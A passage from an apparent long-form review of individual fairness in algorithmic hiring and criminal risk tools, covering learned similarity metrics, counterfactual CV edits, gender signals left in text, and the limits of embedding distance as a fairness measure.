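When people from two groups are hard to compare, Lahoti and colleagues suggest ranking each group separately and linking people at the same level, such as the top tenth of women with the top tenth of men. This avoids asking a possibly biased judge to compare a woman with a man. However, as Lahoti and colleagues acknowledge, it assumes that the same position in each group deserves the same treatment, which is the "relative similarity" that reconciled parity with the Lipschitz condition. Someone who thinks the groups really differ in relevant skills would reject the links.

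They tested the method on three datasets:

- The first was an artificial dataset about graduate admissions, in which a computer model played the part of the judge. Using only 0.17 per cent of the possible pairs, the method achieved 90 per cent consistency, a measure of how often linked people get the same prediction.
- The second covered 1,993 US communities, with the task of predicting which were violent. The links came from residents' star ratings of about 1,500 of them on a review website. Consistency was 68 per cent with all the links and 59 per cent with ratings for a tenth of the training data. The links also made the predictions less accurate.
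- The third contained criminal records from COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. The links came from the tool's own risk scores, ranked separately for African-Americans and others. Consistency was about the same as with rival methods, but the two groups received positive predictions at nearly equal rates.

Nobody in these experiments judged whether two people were equally deserving. The results show that the method can use such judgments, but not that people can make them well.

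In *FairExpand*, Salganik, Salha-Galvan and colleagues (2025) try to extend a small number of similarity judgements to a whole network. Their system first trains a model that keeps items with known similarities close together. A second model then predicts which other pairs of items are similar and adds them to the known ones, and the two steps repeat. The system chooses some of the added pairs at random, because otherwise the predictions stay close to the items that experts have already compared. With the random pairs, more than 40 per cent of the items in the final similarity network were new on every dataset.

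The tests of FairExpand involved sorting items into categories in six public datasets, including citation networks, Amazon purchases and the photo-sharing site Flickr. Each method's score gave 70 per cent of the weight to preserving accuracy and 30 per cent to removing inconsistent treatment of similar items. FairExpand had the best score on five datasets, though its lead was slight on some of them, such as 0.73 against 0.72 on the Cora citation network. It came second on Flickr, by 0.88 to 0.89. On the Coauthor dataset, it removed 91 per cent of the inconsistency, while accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.92 to 0.78. The method of Lahoti and colleagues removed nearly all of the inconsistency, but accuracy fell to 0.46.

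The "expert" similarities in these tests came from a formula that compared the items' recorded features. Salganik and colleagues therefore showed that their system can infer the rest of a formula's results from some of them, which may be easier than doing the same with people's opinions. The random pairs would also be hard to defend in hiring, because a rejected applicant could reasonably ask why the system had counted her as similar to someone nobody had ever compared her with.

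### What happened with human judges

For *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019) recruited 29 Americans who said they had served on a jury, and kept the answers of the 20 who passed attention checks and took at least 45 minutes. Each participant read short descriptions of the same 200 defendants, rated on a five-point scale how likely each defendant was to commit another crime within two years, and decided whether to grant bail.

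The researchers inferred which defendants were similar from ratings of individual defendants, instead of asking for comparisons directly. They reasoned that ratings are easier to find in practice and that a person's ratings reveal the metric behind them. Two of their three learning methods treated defendants with equal ratings as similar. The third derived comparisons from the ratings, so a defendant rated 2 counted as closer to one rated 3 than to one rated 5. Each method used 140 defendants to learn how much weight to give the recorded features, and the researchers tested the resulting metric on the other 60.

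The learned metrics were only slightly better than ordinary geometric distance at predicting a defendant's rating from the ratings of similar defendants, but much better at reproducing which of two defendants was closer to a third. When the researchers repeated the comparison test with COMPAS's own risk scores in place of the human ratings, the best learned metric got between 29 and 38 per cent of the comparisons wrong, against 31 to 40 per cent for geometric distance. Most of these differences were no bigger than the variation Wang and colleagues report, though they call the margin large.

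The judges disagreed widely about whether to grant bail to defendants they considered equally risky. On average, they granted bail to 19 per cent of the defendants they rated extremely likely to reoffend, but one judge granted it to 76.5 per cent and at least one granted it to none. Combining the judges' views into a single metric would hide their disagreement about how much risk justifies detention.

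Another problem is that the ratings were predictions. The judges earned a bonus when their bail decisions matched what the defendants later did. A metric learned from such ratings describes who seems equally risky, and two defendants can seem equally risky for reasons a court should ignore, such as where they live. A hiring metric learned from recruiters' past scores would have the same problem.

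### Do the judges pass on their own bias?

Fleisher's first objection to the metric is that the people who supply the judgements may be biased. Averaging the judgements of many people cancels out random errors, but not a bias that the judges share. If every judge places women 0.05 too far from the strongest candidates, the average of a thousand judges will also be wrong by 0.05. Choosing well-meaning judges doesn't solve the problem, because they may not know that they have the bias.

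Fleisher says he knows of no work on learning these metrics that explicitly considers implicit bias, but Ilvento does propose a check. The system would ask an arbiter whether a sensitive attribute should affect a particular judgement. If the arbiter says no, other arbiters would judge the same people with as much of the sensitive information as possible removed or changed. This tests the arbiters with something like counterfactual pairs and has the same weakness, because a proxy left in the file can still influence all the arbiters.

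This is one reason Fleisher also wants group measures. If the metric places most women far from the strongest men, a large difference in interview rates between men and women would at least prompt someone to look at the metric. He doesn't think the risk of bias makes human judgements useless, because every ethical theory has to start from them.

### Does the metric assume the answer?

Fleisher's second objection would apply even to unbiased judges. He compares two universities that use software trained on their past admissions. The first university has favoured white applicants, and its software predicts that they are more likely to succeed. The prediction is accurate because racism on campus and in the job market holds Black students back. The second university adds points to Black applicants' test scores to allow for unequal access to preparation, so its metric might count a white applicant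 with 1400 points as similar to a Black applicant with 1250.

Both universities can satisfy the Lipschitz condition, each with its own metric, and both metrics take race into account. Most people would consider the first unfair and the second fair, or at least less unfair, but the idea of similarity doesn't explain why. Somebody first has to decide which differences may fairly count. Fleisher had already argued that similar treatment isn't enough for fairness. Here he concludes that individual fairness can't define fairness, because we can't apply it without first judging what is fair.

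A similarity metric borrowed from another field may not be suitable for judging fairness. Dwork and colleagues suggested that a project to find similar heart patients might be a starting point for a metric in health care. Fleisher replies that a system built for diagnosis is unlikely to contain the moral judgements that fairness requires.

One reply is that a metric can still be useful for collecting those judgements. Suppose a panel agrees that a master's degree is worth two years of experience. The Lipschitz condition can then be used to apply that decision to thousands of applicants and detect cases where the employer departed from it. Fleisher finds this reply promising, though it means giving up the claim that individual fairness defines fairness.

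Dwork and colleagues' proposal to make the metric public adds to this reply. If employers had to publish how much they think a master's degree is worth, an applicant without one could ask what it contributes to the job, and a civil rights organisation could work out how the figure affects interview rates. Publication lets people challenge the figure before it affects them, though it doesn't make the figure right.

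Dwork and colleagues cite Rawls in support of a public metric. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (Cerbone, 2021) draws on Rawls to argue that people who have agreed on a metric in advance have some reason to accept its results. This argument is more persuasive for a metric a legislature has debated than for one an employer has only posted on its website. Job applicants rarely get to vote on selection criteria, and they can't easily refuse the criteria if they need the job.

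### What if some qualities have no common scale?

The third objection is that some moral values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale can measure them. In Fleisher's example, a college admissions committee has to choose between Bridget and Claire, who have the same grades and a score of 1300 on the SAT, the US admissions test. Bridget has volunteered for charity, and Claire has won science competitions. The committee values both community and intellectual achievement, and can't decide. Claire then retakes the test and scores 1320, but the committee still can't decide.

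If the two applicants had been exactly equal before, the extra 20 points should have settled the matter. Fleisher turns this into a proof that no metric fits the committee's views. Let A be an ideal student, B Bridget, C Claire with her old score and C⁺ Claire with her new one. He reasons that

- d(A, B) = d(A, C), because the committee couldn't choose at first,
- d(A, B) = d(A, C⁺), because it still can't choose,
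- d(A, C⁺) < d(A, C), because the new score makes Claire's application better.

The first two lines imply that d(A, C⁺) = d(A, C), which contradicts the third.

The proof assumes that whenever the committee can't choose between two applicants, the metric must place them at the same distance from the ideal. A college could instead place Bridget at 0.30, Claire at 0.30 and the improved Claire at 0.29. These numbers would be more precise than the committee's opinion, but they would do little harm, because the Lipschitz condition only limits differences in treatment and wouldn't oblige the college to prefer the improved Claire to Bridget. The objection is more serious when the choice of scale greatly changes a distance, as with Ana, Ben and Carla. If the panel has no good reason to equate a master's degree with either two years' work or six, the metric assigns a precise distance where no precise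 distance is justified.

Fleisher considers replacing the metric with a partial ordering, which ranks some people by similarity and leaves other pairs unranked. He thinks this is promising but weaker, because a ranking doesn't show how large a difference is. He also expects it to rank Bridget and both versions of Claire as tied, although it could place the new Claire above the old one and leave Bridget unranked against either.

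Judges may not need to compare everyone. Lahoti and colleagues use links between only some people, and Ilvento lets arbiters decline to distinguish between close cases. An employer could apply the Lipschitz condition similarly, using distances from the judges for the pairs they feel able to compare and setting every other distance to 1, which imposes no direct limit on how differently those pairs are treated. The choice of which pairs to leave out then matters a great deal. If the judges never compared a woman with a man, the employer could interview every man and no woman without violating the condition.

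## Can a protected attribute be changed or removed in a text?

To check the pair condition, testers copy a CV and try to change only the protected attribute. Even a short CV can reveal an attribute in several places, as in this invented example:

- Anna Kowalska
- Corporal, army engineers, 2010–2014
- Degree in mechanical engineering, 2014–2017; treasurer of the women's engineering society
- Design engineer, pump manufacturer, 2017–2020
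- Career break, 2020–2022
- Maintenance planner, water company, since 2022. Line manager's comment: "She is the person everyone goes to for help"
- Languages: Polish (first language), English (fluent)

A tester would turn this into a man's CV by changing "Anna" to "Adam", "Kowalska" to "Kowalski" (many Polish surnames have a feminine and a masculine form) and "she" to "he". The other details are harder to edit because they give an employer information about more than the applicant's gender.

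| Detail | What it suggests | What else an edit would change |
|---|---|---|
| Women's engineering society | A woman | Her experience of managing money, if the tester deletes the line |
| Career break | More often a woman | Two years of work history, which the tester would have to fill |
| Army service | More often a man | Four years of technical work |
| Polish as first language | Where she grew up | A language skill |
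| "Everyone goes to for help" | More often a woman | The only evidence of how she works with colleagues |

These details don't all suggest the same gender. Someone who saw the CV without the name might guess "man" from the army service or "woman" from the society.

### Swapping, labelling and removing

The simplest edit is to swap the name, but this leaves the other signals in place. If Anna becomes Adam, he is still treasurer of the women's society and still has the career break. A name can also suggest more than gender, so replacing Anna Kowalska with Jack Smith would change her apparent nationality too.

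A tester can instead add an explicit label, such as a line that reads "Gender: male". This makes clear which attribute has changed, and it doesn't alter the applicant's apparent nationality or social class. But many real CVs have no such line, so software may respond to it differently than to a name. Adding the label also leaves every other signal of gender in the text.

Removing signals instead aims to prevent anyone from telling whether a man or a woman wrote the CV. The tester deletes everything known to reveal gender. This can serve as a test, because if the score changes, something in the deleted text affected it. However, that text may have included a qualification, and any signals the tester didn't recognise are still in the CV.

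De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, studied 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations. They trained three kinds of classifier to predict a person's occupation from the biography, then deleted first names and swapped pronouns and titles, so that "she" became "he" and "Mr" became "Ms". The predicted occupation changed for 4.6, 5.5 or 12.2 per cent of the biographies, depending on the classifier. One classifier misclassified some female surgeons as physicians or professors, but classified them correctly when their pronouns were changed to male ones.

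De-Arteaga and colleagues note that the swap shows only which occupation the classifier would have predicted if the same biography had used the other gender's pronouns. It doesn't show what the classifier would have predicted if the person had been of the other gender, because a man with the same career as a woman might have written a different biography. They consider this second question more interesting, but say that nobody can answer it without also changing everything else correlated with gender.

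### How much gender is left after removal

To test whether gender can be removed from a text, De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names and 11 other words, such as "she", "his" and "Mrs". They then trained new classifiers to guess each person's gender from the remaining text. The sample had equal numbers of men and women in each of 21 occupations, so guessing at random or from occupation alone would be right half the time. A classifier that used only which words appeared was right 65.5 per cent of the time, and a neural network was right 68.2 per cent of the time. The most revealing words included "women", "husband" and "mother".

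Removal reduced the differences between men and women in how often the classifiers identified their occupations, with almost no loss of overall accuracy. But large differences remained in some occupations, and women still tended to do worse where they were a minority.

De-Arteaga and colleagues also found that removing words from the training data doesn't necessarily stop a system from using them. They trained a neural network on biographies without pronouns, then gave it biographies with pronouns. This network put more weight on "she" than one trained with pronouns did. They attribute this to the existing word embeddings the network started from, which already related "she" to other words.

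Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, studied removing gender from real job applications. They had 709,000 CVs sent to eight US technology firms, with each applicant's self-reported gender. Where possible, they paired each man's CV with a woman's that had the same level of degree, the same field of study, similar skills and no more than two years' difference in experience. This left 348,000 CVs in which typical differences between men's and women's careers revealed much less about an applicant's gender.

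They measured the remaining information with AUROC, the chance that a classifier rates a randomly chosen woman's CV as more likely to be a woman's than a randomly chosen man's CV. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means the classifier always ranks the two correctly.

| Removed from the CVs | Classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Word counts | 0.85 |
| Names, email addresses and links | Word counts | 0.78 |
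| Also words such as "waitress" and "fraternity" | Word counts | 0.75 |
| Also hobbies | Word counts | 0.75 |
| The same | Language model | 0.82 |
| Also the 1,000 most revealing features | Language model | 0.78 |
| Also the 10,000 most revealing features | Language model | 0.72 |
| Also the 40,000 most revealing features | Language model | 0.54 |

The score rises from 0.75 to 0.82 in the middle of the table although the text is the same. A language model can use context and style as well as individual words, so it may be able to infer a protected attribute from a CV that seemed anonymous when tested with simpler software.

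Many of the words that suggested a person's gender would be hard to list in advance. "Sergeant", "armed" and "forklift" suggested a man, while "ballet" and "wellesley", the name of a women's college, suggested a woman. So did "grace" and "hopper", presumably because of the Grace Hopper conference for women in computing. "Founded" and "surpassed" suggested a man, while "volunteered" and "organized" suggested a woman.

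Parasurama and Sedoc also trained software to predict which applicants the firms had called back. Removing words until the AUROC fell to about 0.7 didn't make these predictions worse. Removing more did, and completely hiding gender made the screening software useless. The lower scores in the table may also exaggerate how well removal worked, because Parasurama and Sedoc didn't retrain the language model after deleting its most revealing features. A model trained on the shortened CVs might have used other clues.

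A high AUROC shows that software could infer gender, not that it does so when scoring candidates. But if past recruiters favoured men, software trained on their decisions may predict those decisions better by using whatever clues to gender remain. Parasurama and Sedoc give the example of a recruiting tool that Amazon trained on its own hiring records. The tool did not receive the applicants' gender, yet it reportedly rated men's CVs higher. Men were more likely to use words such as "executed" and "captured".

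### When a language model writes the CV

In both studies, the software only read the texts. Today an applicant may ask a language model to write her CV before another model scores it. *Automating Inequality?*, published in *PNAS* in November 2026, examined both steps. Antipov (2026) reports in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ* that the researchers had six language models, including GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, write 35,280 CVs for 98 occupations in the US labour market, an average of 60 per model and occupation. The researchers varied only the applicant's gender in the instructions. Their preregistered plan, *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*, also included instructions that didn't mention gender.

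The models' CVs for women put more emphasis on friendliness, helping colleagues and taking on extra duties, which rarely lead to promotion. The researchers then deleted names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, and trained a classifier on the remaining text. It identified the assigned gender 81 per cent of the time.

This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones because language models wrote these CVs, so the clues came from what the models associate with each gender. An applicant who asks a chatbot for help could therefore end up with a CV that reveals her gender more clearly than her own draft did. The differences in wording shrank when the models received details of the applicant's education and experience, presumably because they had less to invent. *The Silicon Ceiling* (2024) reported a similar effect from names alone. In the CVs GPT-3.5 wrote, women had less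 experience, and people with Asian and Hispanic names had markers such as non-native English.

The *PNAS* researchers then asked the models to score the CVs. Men and women scored about equally well across all occupations, but women scored about 2.7 per cent lower in occupations where they hold no more than 10 per cent of the jobs, and higher by a similar amount where they hold more than 80 per cent. Such small differences can matter when there is a cut-off. In a simulated first round of selection for occupations that are less than 10 per cent female, women's chances of getting through were 4.8 percentage points lower than men's.

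Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School, quoted in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), points out that a system can look fair on average without being fair in any particular occupation. The same applies to tests with counterfactual pairs. If changing the gender lowers one applicant's score by 3 points and raises another's by 3, the average change is zero, although both pairs violate the exact pair condition. A tester therefore has to examine the size of each change or report occupations separately.

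The models could score the same finished CV differently when the researchers changed only the applicant's stated gender, but part of the difference in scores came from the phrases chosen when the CV was written. Deleting the stated gender from a finished CV would remove its effect on the score but not the effect of the wording.

Stating gender with an explicit label didn't always have the same effect as signalling it with a name. With a label, the models recommended salaries that were on average 1.6 per cent lower for women, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000. With names, five of the six models still recommended less for women in occupations with a large pay gap, but Antipov notes that GPT 5.4 tended to do the opposite. A tester who used only one of the two methods could have reached the wrong conclusion about that model.

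### Style as a proxy

A tester can remove a women's society from a CV, but it is harder to say what to delete from "the person everyone goes to for help", where no word refers to gender. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention research on LinkedIn profiles in which women described their achievements more modestly than men and were less likely to fill in the optional free-text fields. An empty field can therefore signal gender, and a tester can't remove that signal by deleting text.

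In *Social Norm Bias*, Cheng, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2021) examined whether software that predicts people's occupations from their biographies favours those who write like the majority in their occupation. Using the biographies from *Bias in Bios*, they trained a model to estimate how typical each text was of women's biographies, and compared women in the same occupation with one another. In occupations dominated by men, classifiers tended to give a woman's actual occupation a higher probability if her biography read more like a man's. This was true even of classifiers designed to treat men and women equally as groups.

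Some of those methods adjust each group's results afterwards but keep the order of the people within each group. They did not reduce the effect, because the women who wrote more like men still ranked above the other women. Swapping the name in a text wouldn't reveal the problem, since both versions have the same style.

Chatbots can also respond to style. Dunham (2026), in *AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work*, describes research at Johns Hopkins University in which chatbots gave less formal and less complex replies to language associated with women.

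An early attempt to discount such signals changed how much each word counts. Ordinary keyword matching often uses tf-idf, which gives a word more weight if it appears often in a document but in few documents overall. The software then compares the weights in a CV with those in a job advert. Deshpande, Pan and Foulds (2020), in *Mitigating Demographic Bias in AI-based Resume Filtering*, applied this method to 135 CVs from people seeking accounting and finance jobs in Singapore, 45 each of Chinese, Indian and Malaysian origin. For each of nine adverts, three from each of the three countries, they selected the five closest CVs. Of the 45 selections, only 5 were of Chinese origin, 19 were Indian and 21 were Malaysian.

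Their alternative, fair-tf-idf, reduces the weight of words that are much more common in one group. For each word t, they calculate

p-ratio(t) = the lowest share of CVs containing t in any group ÷ the highest share in any group.

If a word appears in 20 of the 45 Chinese CVs, 10 of the Malaysian ones and 5 of the Indian ones, its ratio is 5/20, or 0.25. A word that is equally common in all three groups has a ratio of 1. The improved version of the method multiplies the usual weight by

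1 / (1 + e^(−λ(p-ratio(t) − τ))),

where τ is roughly the lowest ratio that a word can have without losing much weight, and λ determines how sharp this cut-off is. With λ = 50 and τ = 0.6, a word with a ratio of 0.7 keeps 99 per cent of its weight and a word with a ratio of 0.25 keeps practically none. "China" disappeared from the ten most important words in the Chinese CVs, while "financial" and "management" stayed.

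With these settings, 12 of the 45 selections were of Chinese origin, 14 Indian and 19 Malaysian. Deshpande and colleagues report that accuracy, the share of selected candidates who were qualified, fell only from 90 to 87 per cent. But they measured that accuracy with τ = 0.32, which discounts fewer words, so the two results come from different settings.

Fair-tf-idf also doesn't distinguish proxies for a protected attribute from qualifications. "Mandarin" would probably be much more common in the Chinese CVs and so lose its weight, even if the advert asked for a Mandarin speaker. The accuracy figure wouldn't reflect this, because the people who judged the candidates ignored language requirements. The method also can't easily discount a style made up of ordinary words, because it weights each word separately. Other methods, such as adversarial training, try to remove information about the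 protected attribute from the embedding.

### Languages that mark gender in job titles

In English, "engineer" doesn't reveal whether Anna is a woman, but in Spanish she would be an "ingeniera" and Adam an "ingeniero". Removing her name and pronouns from a Spanish CV would do little to hide her gender, because nearly every job title on it could reveal it.

García-Sardiña, Fabregat and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Gender Bias in Job Title Matching for Grammatical Gender Languages*, studied this in Spanish, German, French and Portuguese. They say they follow fairness through awareness, but describe it as similar outcomes for individuals who differ only in a protected attribute, which is the narrower pair condition. They used Google Translate to translate English job titles into each language, with "He is:" or "She is:" before each title, and corrected the Spanish results by hand. This gave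 60 to 99 test pairs per language. Five embedding models then ranked a long list of other job titles by their similarity to the masculine and feminine forms of each title.

If S and T are the rankings for the feminine and masculine forms, the score for a pair is

RBO = (1/k) × the sum, for d from 1 to k, of |S_d ∩ T_d| / d,

where k is the length of the lists and S_d and T_d are the top d titles in each. The formula calculates what share of the top d titles the rankings have in common, then averages this over every value of d. Identical rankings score 1. García-Sardiña and colleagues give 0.5 as the lowest possible score, for a list and its reverse. For long lists, however, their formula gives about 0.31 in that case, and 0.5 is roughly what two random orders would score.

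The models' average scores were between 0.89 and 0.95 when they ranked masculine job titles, and between 0.83 and 0.95 when they ranked feminine ones. So the two forms usually led to similar rankings, but never to identical ones on average.

These averages can hide large differences at the top of the list. In Spanish, the pair with the lowest score for one of the models was "abogada" and "abogado", the feminine and masculine words for "lawyer". Eight of the top 20 results for the feminine form were junior or supporting roles, with words such as "assistant", "associate" or "intern", compared with two of the top 20 for the masculine form. The feminine list also included "urbanista", a town planner. This is a worst case, but a woman looking for work as a lawyer would have seen much worse suggestions than a man.

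The models seem to match grammatical gender as well as meaning. In Spanish, all five found relevant masculine titles more accurately with a masculine query, and four found relevant feminine titles more accurately with a feminine one. If most adverts use the masculine form, this puts women at a disadvantage even when the models don't associate any occupation with men.

A high score doesn't mean a model is useful. The model least affected by gender in three of the four languages was also the worst of the five at finding relevant jobs. A model that returned the same list for every query would score a perfect 1.

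Instead of deleting every job title, a tester could use the gender-neutral forms that Spanish and German writers have developed, such as "abogade" and "Student:in". But these forms are newer than the gendered ones and probably much rarer in the models' training text. An employer or a model might also treat them as a sign of the applicant's identity or politics.

### When the edited CV describes a different candidate

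The Spanish words "abogada" and "abogado" are close to an ideal pair, because both mean "lawyer" and differ only in gender. But in French, a "couturier" is usually a fashion designer and a "couturière" a dressmaker. Swapping them also changes the occupation, so a difference in their scores for a design job may be justified.

Anna's first language raises the same problem. Changing it from Polish to English might produce two equivalent CVs for a job in maintenance planning, but if the job involves dealing with Polish suppliers, the edit removes a qualification. Whether the two CVs are equivalent therefore depends on the job, just as Dwork and colleagues' metric depends on the task.

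Some edits produce a person who is unlikely to exist. Suppose a tester checks for age discrimination by adding a date of birth. If Anna was born in 1992, she joined the army at 18. Changing the year to 1967 means she joined at 43, which many armies wouldn't allow. The tester could instead move every date back by 25 years, but would then have to invent 25 more years of work, which would make the older applicant more experienced.

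An odd combination can also produce a misleading result. Here are some invented scores for our CV:

| Name | Women's engineering society | Student engineering society |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 70 | 70 |
| Adam | 64 | 70 |

Changing the name to Adam on the original CV, which lists a women's society, lowers the score by 6 points. The same change makes no difference when the CV lists a student society instead. A tester who tried only the original CV might conclude that the software discriminates against men, but the lower score may arise because men's names rarely appeared beside women's societies in the software's training data. That could still harm a real man who belonged to one, but it doesn't show that the software treats men worse in general. Testing all four combinations of name and society shows this difference, but each additional signal doubles the number of versions, so seven signals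 require 128.

If testers change only the name, they can be fairly confident that both candidates deserve the same score, but they learn little about the other signals. If they also change the society, the break, the army service and the style, they test much more, but the two candidates may no longer be equally qualified, so a different score might be justified. Asking a language model to rewrite the whole CV as a man's wouldn't solve this, because the model could add the stereotypes that the *PNAS* researchers found. Kohler-Hausmann's objection that race and gender can't change while everything else stays the same is therefore a practical problem here, even for testers who reject it as philosophy.

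One compromise is to make the edits one at a time and decide how much each may change the score. Suppose the tester allows no difference for changing the name, the pronouns or the society, and a difference of 0.05 for replacing the career break with two more years of work. The Lipschitz condition then limits the total difference between the first and last versions to 0.05. Any larger difference is a violation, and the tester can see which edit caused it. But 0.05 is a distance between two candidates, so a tester who edits anything that might be relevant to the job needs at least part of a similarity metric.

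## Can the distance between two CVs measure how similar the candidates are?

Matching software often turns each CV into an embedding, so it can calculate a distance between any two candidates without an expert's judgment. Using this distance as the similarity metric d is a shortcut. For example, Frazzetto, Ul Haq and colleagues (2025) link 5,461 job candidates by the similarity of their CVs in *From Text to Talent*, assuming that people with comparable CVs suit the same vacancies.

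If u and v are the embeddings of two CVs, the cosine of the angle between them is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

To find u · v, multiply each number in u by the number in the same place in v and add up the results. ‖u‖ is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The simplest distance is then

d(x, y) = 1 − cos(u, v),

which is 0 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles.

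Suppose three nurses apply for a hospital ward job that requires a current nursing licence. Maria and Grace are equally qualified, but Maria writes in short technical phrases and Grace tells stories about her patients. Joan's CV is almost identical to Maria's, except that it gives the date her licence expired.

| Pair | Real difference | Cosine | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria and Grace | Writing style | 0.65 | 0.35 |
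| Maria and Joan | Joan can't legally do the job | 0.97 | 0.03 |

If the hospital is certain to interview Maria, the Lipschitz condition with statistical distance guarantees Joan at least a 97 per cent chance of an interview, but guarantees Grace only a 65 per cent chance. A sensible metric would put Grace at distance 0 from Maria and Joan at distance 1.

### Wording, topic and length

Real embeddings can place a statement closer to one with the opposite meaning than to a paraphrase. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) took 20 short statements and compared small edits that reversed their meaning with complete rewordings that kept it. The reversal moved the embedding less than the rewording in all 180 comparisons, across nine model set-ups. In a separate test, changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" gave a cosine similarity of 0.96 between the two versions.

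Embeddings do reflect meaning to some extent, though. When Frias compared reversals of a sentence's meaning with rewordings that shared equally many words with the original, the reversal usually moved the embedding more. But a reversal normally changes only a word or two, while a faithful rewording changes most of the sentence, so the reversal can still end up closer to the original. The test sets were small and contained no CVs, but two CVs can also differ by only a few words when one candidate's licence is valid and the other's has expired.

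Similarity of topic can also be a misleading measure of how similar candidates are. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) points out that which texts a model places close together depends on what it was trained to do. LinkedIn's model was trained on job applications, so it probably places people close together if they apply for similar jobs, whether or not they are equally good at them.

The length of a CV may also affect how similar it appears to others. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) cut 20,000 Reddit comments from 150 words to ten. The average cosine similarity between the comments fell from 0.61 to 0.45 under one model but barely changed under another. The first result conflicts with *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), a study of job applications, which describes cosine similarity as independent of document length. Under a model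 sensitive to length, two people with long CVs might look more alike than two people with short ones, whatever their experience. If women leave more optional fields empty, as the research on LinkedIn profiles suggests, this could also affect men and women differently.

The choice of model also determines how strict the fairness condition is. Liu and Shu found that random pairs of comments had an average cosine of 0.11 under one model, 0.52 under a second and 0.92 under a third, which correspond to distances of 0.89, 0.48 and 0.08. An employer using the third model would have to treat almost everybody alike, while one using the first could treat unrelated applicants almost as differently as it liked. Somebody could rescale the distances, but they would then have to decide how much difference in treatment is acceptable, and using the distance between CVs was supposed to avoid that judgement.

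The formula 1 − cos also has a mathematical fault, because small steps between two applicants can add up to less than the direct distance between them. Two applicants whose embeddings are 60 degrees apart are at distance 0.5. If nine other applicants are spaced evenly between them, neighbours are 6 degrees apart, which is a distance of only 0.0055, and the ten steps add up to 0.055. The Lipschitz condition applies to every pair along the way, so the chances of the two applicants at the ends can differ by at most 5.5 percentage points instead of 50. More applicants in between would reduce the limit further. Using the angle itself as the distance solves this, because ten steps of 6 degrees still add up to 60.

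### One distance for every vacancy

Dwork and colleagues' metric is specific to a task, but a CV has the same embedding whatever job its owner applies for, so the distance between Maria's and Joan's CVs is the same for every job. For a post teaching anatomy, Joan's expired licence might not matter, and 0.03 could be about right.

A tester could take the vacancy into account by scoring each CV against the advert and using the difference between the scores as the distance. The scores would still depend partly on wording. *Mira-Embeddings-V1* (2026) notes that adverts state future requirements in the imperative while CVs describe past experience, and that general-purpose models handle this mismatch poorly. If the scores come from the software under test, the software can't fail the test, because the difference in treatment and the permitted difference are the same number.

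### Distance and gender

The embedding may also contain the protected attribute. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) removed explicit signs of gender from biographies and then predicted gender from their embeddings with 74.5 to 80.2 per cent accuracy, depending on the embedding model.

A classifier may find gender in an embedding even if gender adds little to the distance between two people, because an embedding can have thousands of entries and the pattern the classifier uses may hardly affect the total. But if gender alone put every woman 0.05 away from an otherwise identical man, the condition would allow the two groups' interview rates to differ by up to 5 percentage points.

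### Testing a model against itself

A more basic problem arises when the distance comes from the model under test. Let u and v be the embeddings of two CVs and w the embedding of the advert, all scaled to length 1. The software scores the candidates u · w and v · w, and we can treat these scores as their chances of an interview. If the metric is the ordinary geometric distance between the two CVs' embeddings, then

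|u · w − v · w| = |(u − v) · w| ≤ ‖u − v‖.

The inequality holds because the dot product of u − v with a vector of length 1 can't be larger than the length of u − v. So the software satisfies the condition for every pair of candidates and every advert, whatever it has learned. If it has learned to score women 0.3 lower than equally qualified men, it must have placed their embeddings at least 0.3 apart, so the condition permits the gap.

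The software could fail the test with another formula, such as 1 − cos. But a bias that pushes two CVs apart would still increase both the permitted difference and the actual one.

If the tester uses a different embedding model from the matching system's, the system no longer passes automatically, but the two models may have learned the same associations from similar texts. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes embeddings compared by cosine as the core of modern matching systems, so a tester who measures similarity by embedding distance is likely to be checking one embedding model with another.

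### Comparing skills instead of texts

A tester could instead list each candidate's skills, licences, qualifications and experience, and compare the lists. "Licence: expired" would be a separate entry, and Grace's storytelling would make no difference if the lists were accurate. The tester could choose which entries matter for each vacancy. If the lists don't come from the software under test, the comparison isn't circular. Proxies are harder to avoid, since a language or a women's college might still appear on a list.

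*Privacy-Preserving AI-Enabled Decentralized Learning and Employment Records System* (2026) uses a simple version of this idea to match people to jobs:

overlap = number of required skills the candidate has ÷ number of required skills.

In its example, a candidate for a Java developer's job has eight of the ten required skills, so the overlap is 80 per cent. But two nurses could both score 80 per cent even if one lacks a licence and the other lacks experience with a particular computer system. A metric therefore has to weight the skills, which raises the same kind of question as how many years' work a master's degree is worth. The system also uses embeddings to recognise synonyms and near matches, so its results again depend partly on wording.

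Frazzetto and colleagues show that comparing candidates by their skills takes a lot of work. They used GPT-4 to extract soft skills, hard skills, industry, education and languages from each CV, then embedded each item separately and linked candidates who had similar items. Of the 9.9 million links, 78 per cent came from languages and fewer than 2 per cent from hard skills. The closest matches for "english" included both "english (school)" and "english (native)", which are very different qualifications for a job that requires fluent English.

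They then used the links, together with results from a questionnaire about habits and behaviour, to predict which of four stages each candidate had reached in 39 real selection processes. Balanced accuracy, which gives each stage equal weight, was between 20 and 30 per cent, while guessing would give 25. This does little to support the assumption that similar CVs mean similar suitability. It doesn't prove that comparing skills is useless, because about 95 per cent of applicants had not got past the first stage, which makes prediction difficult.

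A skills list also leaves out anything it has no entry for. It could omit Grace's account of calming a frightened patient, which may be the best evidence of her ability.

### Learning similarity from people's judgements

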